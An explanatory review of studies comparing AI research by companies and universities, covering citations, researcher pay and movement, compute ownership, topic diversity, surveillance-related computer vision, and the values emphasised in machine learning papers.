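Shares of papers and citations don't settle whether companies or universities do better research. Färber and Tampakis point out that quality includes plausibility, originality and usefulness to society, as well as relevance to other scientists. Citations mainly measure relevance to other scientists. They also favour widely used tools. For example, the highly cited papers that Liang and colleagues mention include the one on Adam, a method for training neural networks. A careful paper showing that a popular method fails might save researchers more time but get far fewer citations.

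Companies also have advantages that raise citations without making the research more careful. They can afford experiments that few others can run, and people may take a result more seriously if it comes from Google. Färber and Tampakis describe an earlier study by Hartmann and Henkel, which found no significant difference in citations between company and university papers in a sample of 15,000 conference papers from 2004 to 2016. This gives some reason to doubt that company research is better in general, since it would be odd if companies had been no better for all those years and then became several times better just as deep learning took off.

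Part of the gap may also come from who works at companies. Färber and Tampakis cite research by Jurowetzki and colleagues showing that AI researchers whose work already had a high citation impact were more likely to leave universities for companies. Their later papers would count towards the company average even if the move had no effect on how often those papers were cited.

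## The company share of researchers, models and computing power

Companies' share of AI researchers is much larger than their share of AI papers. In the American payroll data that Akcigit and colleagues assembled, industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Companies have an even larger share of the most prominent AI models and of compute, the computing power that trains and runs them.

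### Researchers and their pay

The payroll records come from the US Census Bureau and cover over 95% of private-sector jobs. Akcigit and colleagues counted people as AI researchers if the field they had published in most was one of seven, including machine learning, data science and mathematical optimisation. This gave them 42,000 people.

Payroll records show where researchers work each quarter, whether or not they publish again, while publication records show an author's employer only when a new paper comes out. If a researcher publishes at Stanford, joins Amazon in 2015 and never publishes again, publication records last place her at Stanford, and she then drops out of the counts. This problem is common because researchers who leave universities for companies publish much less afterwards.

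Payroll records have the opposite weakness, because people stay in the data even if they give up research. Someone who wrote one machine-learning paper as a student and now manages software projects at a bank still counts as an AI researcher in industry, but company researchers who have never published don't count. The records also miss some doctoral students on stipends, which lowers the university total. The team could match only 63% of the author entries on papers to a person. The 68% is the share of published AI authors who work outside higher education, some of whom may no longer do research.

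Industry's share grew even though universities were also adding AI researchers. In the early 2000s the data include about 3,800 AI researchers at universities and 3,500 in industry. By about 2020 there were 12,000 at universities and 22,500 in industry.

Pay diverged most among the highest earners. The table shows roughly what someone needed to earn to be in the top 1% or 10% of AI researchers in each sector.

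| Annual pay in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Universities, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The pay gap between industry and universities at the top 1% grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields it grew by 75%, so most of the change is specific to AI. The industry figures are probably too low, since they exclude stock options that people have not yet exercised. Average pay for AI researchers at universities fell by 22% after inflation, but this probably reflects a growing number of doctoral students and part-time teachers more than pay cuts for professors.

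As pay rose, the share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year increased from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, all of the growth in departures by younger researchers came from moves to companies that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Akcigit and colleagues connect this to the Transformer, which gave an advantage to companies with plenty of data and compute. Part of the change may be an artefact of the 20-year cutoff, though, because Google turned 20 in 2018.

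### Notable models

Stanford HAI counted 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them (91.6%) without university partners, companies and universities built five together, universities built one alone, and the other two came from elsewhere. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90% of notable models and universities produced none, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

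The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its staff choose models by hand, for reasons such as a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or many citations. Stanford HAI cautions that the list is not a census. A university model that sorts images of cells for one laboratory would normally not appear on it, however useful.

These criteria probably favour companies, especially for recent models. The best results on many tests now require expensive training runs. University models can also qualify through citations, but citations take time to build up, and Stanford HAI used the list as it stood on February 12, 2026. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so more university models from 2025 may appear later, but even ten more would leave companies with 83%.

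An earlier version of the database also admitted models because they were widely used, which favors companies with millions of customers. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) therefore left out models that qualified only through use, such as Stable Diffusion and AlphaFold 2. Among models in the top quarter for training compute in their time, the share built by universities alone still fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies alone built 81% of these models in 2022.

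### Who owns and uses the chips

In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, and that of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

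To add up different chips, these estimates convert them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI estimates total sales from chipmakers' accounts, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. The data don't give a university share because buyers outside the main categories go into "Other", which would include most universities.

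*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the private share of computing performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share belonging to governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's total, and the true private share may be higher because governments disclose more about their machines than companies do. El Capitan, the largest known public system in March 2025, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

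Chip owners often rent out their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the ones they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These figures are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or runs the systems that choose adverts and posts on social media.

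Even the leading developers use only part of their compute for research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve users. Ownership figures are therefore a poor guide to how much compute goes into research, but the gap with universities is still enormous. Half of OpenAI's total is equivalent to about 870,000 H100s, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU). One of the strongest university clusters, at Harvard's Kempner Institute, has about 1,100 GPUs. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reports that the university may buy a second cluster of that size. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, 2,000 times the $25 million Harvard may spend.

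Most academics have far less computing power than Harvard. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing.

### How the compute divide affects university research

Besiroglu and colleagues found that in papers at NeurIPS 2021, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams'. About 30% of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped university teams. It isn't clear how many papers this comparison covers, because a chart refers to 2,333 papers but the description of the methods mentions a random sample of 519.

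The difference is greatest for large models that learn from unlabelled data, such as language models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest model of this type from a university-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. It used less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model, even though the team had access to supercomputers at a national laboratory.

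Besiroglu and colleagues argue that universities have responded by choosing topics that need less compute and by studying models that companies release. To test the first idea, they counted compute-related words, such as "GPU", "large-scale" and "memory", in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from 25 areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. Where these words became 10% more common, the share of papers from universities alone fell by about 1.7%.

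This fits the argument, but the causation could run the other way. Company abstracts used such words increasingly often. If companies moved into an area for commercial reasons, the words would therefore become more common there, even if compute had not driven any university researchers away.

For the second idea, they counted NeurIPS papers that studied or adapted BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The number rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, or about 3% of that year's papers. The count includes company papers, so it doesn't show that universities in particular turned to company models. The stronger reason to believe they did is that a researcher with four GPUs can study a released model but cannot train a comparable one.

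More money for chips would probably close only part of the gap between universities and companies. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that universities also lack engineers who can run large clusters, and that academics may be less interested in small improvements to well-explored methods. Some university teams use little compute because their research doesn't need it.

Evidence on whether more computing power leads to more successful papers is mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that citations per paper are only modestly related to the number of GPUs an institution has, but more strongly related to total processing speed, which also reflects how good the GPUs are. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of leading language-processing conferences, reaches a more sceptical conclusion, as its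 title indicates. Neither result means that a researcher with four GPUs could have done the same research as one with a thousand, because the data do not include projects that researchers lacked the computing power to attempt.

### Deep learning as a natural experiment

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined whether the growing need for compute had shifted AI research towards companies and elite universities. The study used the 2012 result of ImageNet, an annual image recognition contest, which a neural network trained on GPUs won by a wide margin. Few researchers had expected GPUs to make such a difference. Deep learning, the use of large neural networks, then spread quickly through AI but had less effect on other parts of computer science.

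They collected 171,394 papers that appeared at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing. They rejected an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison, which compares changes over time in two groups, because it assumes that the groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. They could not confirm this for company papers, so they used a generalised synthetic control, which predicts how each AI conference would have developed without the surprise. The model is

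Yᵢₜ = θᵢₜDᵢₜ + βNᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ

*Y* is the number of papers from a group, such as companies, at conference *i* in year *t*. *D* is 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onwards and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the conference's total number of papers. *f* represents unmeasured trends that conferences share, and *λ* is how strongly those trends affect each conference. *α* and *η* account for lasting differences between conferences and for changes that affect all conferences equally in a given year, and *ε* is random error.

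The method estimates the shared trends from the 47 other conferences and uses the years before 2012 to work out how each AI conference responds to those trends. It then projects the number of papers at each AI conference as if 2012 had been an ordinary year. The effect, *θ*, is the difference between the actual number and this projection. The table gives the average effect per AI conference per year for two ways of counting papers.

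| Group | At least one author | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

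The gains of companies and elite universities overlap, because many of the extra papers were joint work. Papers written jointly by companies and universities rose by 41 per conference per year, while papers by companies alone rose by eight. With fractional counting, every group of universities below the top 50 lost ground relative to the projection, though these universities may still have published more papers than before.

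The design assumes that, without deep learning, AI conferences would have kept responding to shared trends as they had before 2012. Two checks support this assumption. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect in the years before 2012 when they treated 2009 as the year of the surprise, and they found none at two software engineering conferences after 2012.

The design also assumes that deep learning did not affect the 47 comparison conferences. If companies moved researchers from other subjects into AI, they would publish fewer papers at those conferences, and the estimated effect on AI would be too large. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that this may have inflated their estimates for later years. Their adjustment for conference size may also be a problem, because deep learning helped AI conferences grow far larger than most of the others.

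Even if these assumptions hold, the comparison measures the effect of deep learning as a whole, which increased the demand for data and trained people as well as compute. To isolate compute, Ahmed and Wahed took OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute used to train the best-known models. After 2012, years with more compute had many more company papers at AI conferences, slightly more papers from elite universities and fewer from universities ranked below 100. But each year has only one compute figure, and the figures mostly rise, so anything else that grew over the period could produce the same pattern.

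Abstracts at AAAI, a large AI conference, give more direct support. From 2012 to 2018, abstracts from large technology companies and top-50 universities mentioned GPUs more than those from universities ranked 301–500. The lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. Compute therefore probably explains part of the shift, but pay at the top of industry was also rising quickly in those years. A university that could not afford many GPUs probably could not match company salaries either, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to its decline.

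## Whether companies study different topics

Companies have far more compute than universities and have products to sell, which could lead them to study different topics. They might devote a larger share of their papers to particular topics, or they might cover fewer topics.

### Measuring topics and diversity

Researchers who study tens of thousands of papers cannot sort them all by hand, so many use a topic model, a program that groups papers by the words in them. The program usually works from abstracts, after removing very common words such as "the". It finds words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, such as "MRI", "scans" and "imaging", and treats each cluster as a topic. It then describes each paper as a mix of topics, for example 60% medical imaging and 40% neural networks. The program doesn't name the topics, so people read the word lists, choose labels and discard clusters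 of filler words.

A diversity index turns a portfolio into a single number. A common one is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the share of papers on topic *i*. Entropy is zero if every paper is on one topic, and it is highest if all topics have equal shares. Suppose there are only four topics:

| | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 25% | 70% |
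| Robotics | 25% | 10% |
| Medical imaging | 25% | 10% |
| Ethics and law | 25% | 10% |
| Entropy | 2.00 bits | 1.36 bits |

The company figure equals the entropy of 2.6 equally common topics, so by this measure the company portfolio is about two thirds as broad. Entropy doesn't show which topics a group prefers. It would be the same if 70% of the company papers were about robotics. Small groups tend to look narrow because they miss rare topics by chance, so careful studies compare samples of equal size.

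### Company papers on arXiv up to 2020

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, applied these methods to arXiv. They downloaded all 1.84 million articles posted there up to August 2020, selected about 89,000 from four AI categories, and added papers from other categories that used AI terms unusually often. Their topic model produced 750 topics. They discarded 193, most of which were lists of generic academic words.

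They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly papers are spread over topics, as in the example above. The Rao–Stirling index also reflects how unrelated the topics are, so a mix of robotics and law scores higher than a mix of two kinds of image recognition. Weitzman's index measures how different the topics are, regardless of how many papers each has. They used three versions of each, for a total of nine measures.

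One study repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on all nine measures. About 60% of papers with a company author also had a university author, so the study did not compare companies alone with universities alone. The group without company authors also included papers from hospitals and government laboratories, which may have made it more diverse.

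The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, allowing for how much each published. Companies' research was less diverse in eight of the nine simplest models, but only two of the nine estimates were more than twice their standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance. The paper's table marks all nine as at least weakly significant, including one that is only 0.15 standard errors from zero, so the markings must be wrong. Perhaps a typical company covers nearly as many topics as a university of similar output, but companies mostly cover the same topics as each other, which would make their combined research narrow.

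MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the organisations with the least diverse research, along with Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. Smaller universities outside the United States may therefore contribute much of the variety in university research.

The topics themselves differed more clearly:

| More common in papers with a company author | More common in other papers |
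|---|---|
| Recommendation systems | Patients and clinical care |
| Online advertising | Medical scans |
| Running software on GPUs | Infections and pandemics |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Law and ethics |
| Recurrent neural networks | Particle swarm optimisation |
| Adversarial examples | Autonomous driving |

Most of the company topics either have an obvious commercial use or belong to compute-heavy deep learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards, and adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a model. Particle swarm optimisation, which is not one of the company topics, is an older search method that doesn't depend on neural networks.

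Autonomous driving is an odd case, since many companies were spending heavily on self-driving cars. They may have kept much of that research private. Klinger and colleagues expected that including unpublished work would make company research look even narrower, but it could also add topics such as driving.

*Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)* (2024) found a similar division in information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Universities covered more types of topic, while companies concentrated on particular platforms and commercial uses such as web search, video and social media.

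### Since the rise of language models

The arXiv data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show how companies and universities differ today. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) tested the difference again on about 9,250 papers from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to software. The papers were about computer vision, language processing, classifiers or expert systems. About 80% were by universities and other public or nonprofit institutions, 15% were joint work with companies and 5% were by companies alone.

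Houssard measured topic diversity as the entropy of OpenAlex topic labels, averaged over 1,000 samples of equal size. University papers were more diverse in all four areas. Papers with a company author also combined topics in more conventional ways, which fits the earlier finding that company papers have less unusual reference lists. But the study included only about 470 papers by companies alone and left out research without public code. It also doesn't show whether the gap in diversity grew or shrank as language models spread.

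Joint papers resembled company papers more than university papers. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, similarly found that joint projects tended to cover topics companies already favoured, based on about 17,000 papers on language models. Houssard suggests that a single company author is enough to shift a project towards company interests. Alternatively, companies may choose partners who already work on those topics.

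Language models have become a leading topic across the field. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that by 2025 they had overtaken reinforcement learning and other topics that had long led at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Older subjects, such as optimisation and graph neural networks, still had many papers at NeurIPS, though their shares of papers fell.

Researchers disagree about whether the whole field has narrowed. Klinger and colleagues found that diversity rose after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) finds that topic shares became more equal until about 2012 and less equal afterwards. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that computer science papers are becoming more alike as the discipline concentrates on deep learning and generative AI.

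*Paper Espresso* (2026) concludes, by contrast, that AI research is broadening. Its main evidence is that topic entropy stays near 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics, while up to 408 new topics appear each month. Language models, the most common topic, account for 13.6% of papers. This evidence is hard to interpret because entropy depends on how finely a study divides its topics. Splitting "language models" into ten narrower labels would raise entropy even if researchers kept studying the same subjects.

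The same problem affects comparisons between companies and universities. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes universities as concentrating on efficiency, robustness and theory, and companies as concentrating on running large models quickly and at scale. A study that treats language models as one broad topic would miss this kind of difference.

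### Trends and social impact at major conferences

Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, used a simpler method. They searched the full text of 10,772 papers published between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR (the main computer vision conference). They classified papers as company, university or mixed by looking for names in the affiliations, using a list of 34 company names that included the Vector Institute.

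To see who took up new subjects first, the researchers searched papers for the terms "adversarial" and "reinforcement". On average, the share of papers with these terms was 11.5 percentage points higher for companies than for universities, which were about two years behind. The pattern was similar for "convolution" and "deep".

This supports a difference in timing, but Hagendorff and Meding chose terms they already knew had become popular. Companies may have been just as early with ideas that failed. Companies can also use a term early without having invented the method. For example, researchers at the University of Montreal invented generative adversarial networks, one of the methods behind the word "adversarial". The delay also doesn't show that universities copied the companies.

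Hagendorff and Meding found almost no difference between company and university papers in their attention to social impact. They searched the papers for nine terms, including "privacy", "security", "fairn" (to catch "fairness") and "ethic". Use of the terms differed by 3.1 percentage points between the two groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 6.0. It was growing by 3.2 points a year, so the difference was about equal to one year's growth. They concluded that universities have no ethical "superiority" over companies.

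This seems to contradict the arXiv study, where ethics, law and health were less common in company papers, but the two studies measured different things. Hagendorff and Meding counted any paper that contained one of their nine terms, even in its reference list, so a paper that mentions privacy once counts as much as one entirely about privacy. The arXiv study measured what papers were mainly about, and it covered work that would not normally appear at these three conferences. Companies also have commercial reasons to work on privacy and security, and none of the nine terms was about health.

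*How Good Is NLP?* (2021), a study of language processing research, gives some support to the arXiv result. It classified papers at the 2020 ACL conference by their first author's employer. Universities published several times as many papers on social good as companies did, a larger gap than their share of all papers (389 of 570) would explain. Companies had no papers on the ethics of language processing. The study covers only one conference in one year, and companies may do such work without publishing it. Still, companies probably publish fewer papers devoted to ethics or health, even if their papers on other topics mention social issues about as often.

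### Surveillance in computer vision

Computer vision is a harder case because universities and companies might both contribute to surveillance, a use that people usually associate with companies and governments. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, linked more than 19,000 CVPR papers from 1990 to 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published the study in 2025, and Nature Asia (2025) gives the same totals.

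Six people closely read a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents. They judged that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people, and 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents targeted human bodies or body parts. For the full set, Kalluri and colleagues counted a patent as surveillance if it contained at least one word from a list of words indicating data about people, their bodies or the spaces they use. They checked each word against ten randomly chosen patents and dropped the unreliable words.

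Among papers cited by at least one patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. Kalluri and colleagues also found that, at 74% of institutions with at least ten patent-cited papers, surveillance patents cited more than half of those papers. This was true of all the most prolific institutions, which included both large technology companies and elite universities.

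The pattern is therefore not limited to companies. But the 50% threshold could hide a difference in degree, since a company with 95% and a university with 55% would both pass it. The study also measures how patent holders used the research, which may differ from what the researchers chose to study.

How much computer vision research counts as surveillance research depends heavily on the definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that papers on algorithms that could be used to surveil people, such as facial recognition, made up less than 10% of computer vision research between 2015 and 2019. Kalluri and colleagues count far more, including work on detecting pedestrians and on analysing scenes in homes, offices and streets. Their definition reflects how widely people can apply the research, but it also includes systems that stop cars from hitting pedestrians.

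A shared pattern doesn't show whether companies influenced universities. Companies could have drawn universities into this work, or both could have inherited it from a field with military roots. Half of the patented papers from the 1990s already had surveillance patents, well before companies' recent growth in AI research. That share rose over the same decades as company involvement, but the supply of cameras and online images also grew in that period.

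### Specialisation or a method that works

Even a clear difference in topics may be harmless, because companies and universities might be specialising in what they do best. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* suggests this when it calls their contributions different and hard to replace. A company with millions of users is well placed to study recommendation systems, and a university with a teaching hospital to study medical scans.

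Specialisation by individual companies can't fully explain the arXiv result. If each company specialised in something different, company research as a whole would be broad. It was narrow because companies shared many of the same interests. They may share them because they sell similar products, have similar resources or agree about which methods work.

Agreement about methods is a reasonable explanation. Companies concentrated on deep learning before 2020, and it has since produced most of the field's progress. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some diversity may be "dysfunctional", for instance if university researchers keep using old techniques because they lack the skills or equipment to change. A diversity index does not distinguish good ideas that have been neglected from methods that deserve to be.

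They value diversity mainly because nobody can reliably tell the two apart in advance. Backpropagation, the method for training neural networks that made deep learning possible, had little practical success for decades. If everyone had dropped it, deep learning might have come much later.

This argument supports keeping unfashionable topics alive, but a topic can survive in a fast-growing field even if its share of papers falls. A drop in the number of people working on a topic, or in their access to the equipment they need, would therefore be a better warning sign than a fall in topic diversity.

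## What values machine learning papers emphasise

Researchers who study the same topic can give different reasons why their work matters. One team working on facial recognition might stress that its method beats earlier ones, and another that its method works equally well for every skin colour. A topic model would group the two teams' papers together, so some researchers capture the difference with content analysis, coding passages of text by fixed rules and then counting the codes.

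*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study in this field. It looked for uplifted values, which are properties that a paper presents as merits, such as accuracy or fairness.

### Reading 100 papers line by line

Birhane and colleagues studied 100 of the most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six people labelled over 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, where authors usually explain why their work is worth reading.

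The researchers built the list of values as they read. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier writing, so that they would notice if these were missing. They then read ten randomly chosen papers, adding a value whenever a sentence praised something not yet on the list, and discussed each label until everyone agreed. They read the remaining papers in the same way and could still add values by consensus. Finally, they merged values that overlapped. For example, accuracy and state-of-the-art results became part of "performance", and speed, low cost and low memory use became part of "efficiency". The published results cover 59 values.

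The readers could give one sentence several labels. When a paper proposed a "simple and fast algorithm", they recorded simplicity, speed and novelty. An appendix later added to an earlier version of the study, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), lists 100 randomly chosen sentences with their labels. Two are labelled "beneficence", the ethical principle of doing good, but both are about technical advantages, such as better results on test data. These examples suggest that ethical values, already rare in the study's results, were even rarer than the counts imply.

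The readers also scored how well each paper connected its work to a social need and whether it discussed possible harm, and they recorded the authors' employers and funders.

### How often two readers agreed

Different people can read the same sentence differently, so pairs of readers independently labelled 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time. That sounds high, but two people who rarely apply a label will agree on most sentences just because both leave it off. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

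κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses the label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose that two readers decide whether each of 100 sentences uplifts fairness:

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 7 | 6 | 13 |
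| Reader A: no | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 87 sentences, so *pₒ* is 0.87. By chance, both would say yes 0.13 × 0.14 = 1.8% of the time and no 0.87 × 0.86 = 74.8% of the time, so *pₑ* is 0.766. Kappa is (0.87 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766), or about 0.44. If both readers had said yes to about half the sentences, the same 87% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.74.

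Two kappa values have been reported for this study. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the work, gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, which is just high enough to count as "substantial" agreement by a common convention. The published paper gives 0.45, or "moderate" agreement, using a variant of kappa that allows several labels per item. The two values aren't directly comparable, but 0.45 is the one that applies to the published results.

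The readers agreed more on broader questions. Their rankings of the values from most to least common were similar, with a Kendall's W of 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. Kappa was 0.60 for connection to social needs and 0.79 for discussion of harm, but the 0.79 depends on very few papers because almost every paper got the lowest score for harm.

### What the papers emphasised

The thesis and the published paper cover the same 100 papers, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the counts depend on the coding.

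| Uplifted value | Share of papers, thesis (2021) | Share of papers, published (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 87% | 96% |
| Generalisation | 79% | 89% |
| Building on past work | 79% | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 72% | 85% |
| Efficiency | 73% | 84% |
| Novelty | 63% | 77% |

Generalisation means that a method works beyond the data or task used to develop it. The published shares are 9 to 14 percentage points higher than the earlier ones, but the order hardly changed, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

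Social needs were much less prominent. Of the 100 papers, 68 did not mention one, and 17 mentioned one without explaining how the work would meet it. The other 15 explained the connection, 11 of them partially and four rigorously. One paper discussed possible harm and another briefly mentioned it. The other 98 did not mention harm, including papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in videos. None of the 100 papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

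Company ties rose sharply between the two periods:

| Share of the highly cited papers with | 2008–2009 | 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A company author | 24% | 55% |
| A Big Tech author | 13% | 47% |
| A company author or company funding | 45% | 79% |
| A Big Tech author or Big Tech funding | 21% | 66% |

Birhane and colleagues defined Big Tech as the 14 companies from *The Grey Hoodie Project* plus DeepMind. The share of papers with university ties fell to 81%, slightly above the share with company ties. Company ties were also more common among these papers than at the conferences in general. Ahmed and Wahed found company authors on 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers in 2019.

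### No comparison between companies and universities

These two results do not show that companies brought their values into machine learning, because Birhane and colleagues did not compare the values in company papers with those in university papers, or the values in 2008–2009 with those in 2018–2019. They leave comparisons between groups of papers to future work. They describe the growing role of companies as "consistent with" values that concentrate power, and cite others for the argument that one causes the other.

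The results limit how much company and university papers could differ on some values. Only four papers did not uplift performance. If half of the sample came from each period, about 40 papers had a company author and 60 did not. Even if all four exceptions were in the same group, at least 90% of that group's papers would still have uplifted performance. Nearly all of the papers scored zero for possible harm, so the groups could not differ much there either. They could differ more on novelty or efficiency, and somebody could check this using the team's published annotations, but comparing 40 papers with 60 would reveal only large differences.

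The study is evidence that highly cited machine learning papers mostly emphasised technical merits and rarely discussed social needs or harm, and that company ties to such papers rose steeply over ten years. It is not evidence that companies and universities differ in what they emphasise, or that companies influenced the research.

### Whether highly cited papers are typical

The sample consists of highly cited papers, which might emphasise performance more than ordinary papers do because citations favour widely used methods.

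Birhane and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose influential papers because these reflect and shape what the field values. This defence is fair if the conclusions are only about influential papers, but they also describe the values of machine learning as a discipline.

Birhane and colleagues tried to extend their results by training simple programs on their labelled sentences and running them on all ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008 to 2020. The relative frequency of the values was broadly similar to that in the original results, but the programs were poor at recognising most values. On 300 sentences set aside for testing, most values had an F1 score of about 0.5 or less, and some scored zero. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Only a few values, including performance, scored above 0.75,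 probably because authors express them with a small set of words such as "accurate". The team advises readers to be highly sceptical of this extension.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, provide better evidence. They reduced the list to ten values and studied 226,600 abstracts from 86 computer science venues between 2013 and 2022, without selecting papers by citations. Two people labelled 1,032 sentences and settled disagreements by discussion. The team then wrote lists of words that signal each value and tested them on 30% of the labelled sentences, with F1 scores from 0.71 to 0.88.

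They found that AI fields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty, much as the highly cited papers did. The sampling objection therefore doesn't seem to undermine the main ranking. It still applies to the figures on harm, because authors seldom discuss harm in abstracts, even if they do so later in the paper.

Jiang and colleagues also found that seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade. Researchers may have come to care more about these values, or they may have learned to advertise their work more explicitly as competition for conference places grew. The study did not compare companies with universities, and it lists funding sources as a topic for future research.

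### Coding values with language models

Reading 100 papers took Birhane and colleagues more than a year, so having language models do the coding would save time. Jiang and colleagues tried this and found that their word lists did better than prompted language models on at least five of the ten values, while the models were slightly better at detecting novelty and simplicity. *Research Borderlands* (2025), a study of how writing differs between research communities, also used a word list for values and tested it on the sentences Jiang and colleagues had labelled. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

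*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to code the full text of about 50,000 robotics papers posted on arXiv between 2015 and early 2026. Fewer than 7.5% of the papers mentioned any social, ecological or sustainability impact, and the share stayed roughly flat throughout. Fewer than 5% gave sustainability as a motive for the work. This suggests that, at least in robotics, the lack of attention to social effects extends well beyond highly cited papers and continued after 2019.

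The model had to support each judgement with quotations from the paper. The overall patterns held when the researchers repeated the coding in separate runs and with four different models. These checks show that the coding was consistent, but several models could make the same mistake, and the researchers had no set of papers labelled by people to test whether the coding was correct. The model may also have applied one criterion too loosely, since it classified 99.7% of the papers as relevant to at least one of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.

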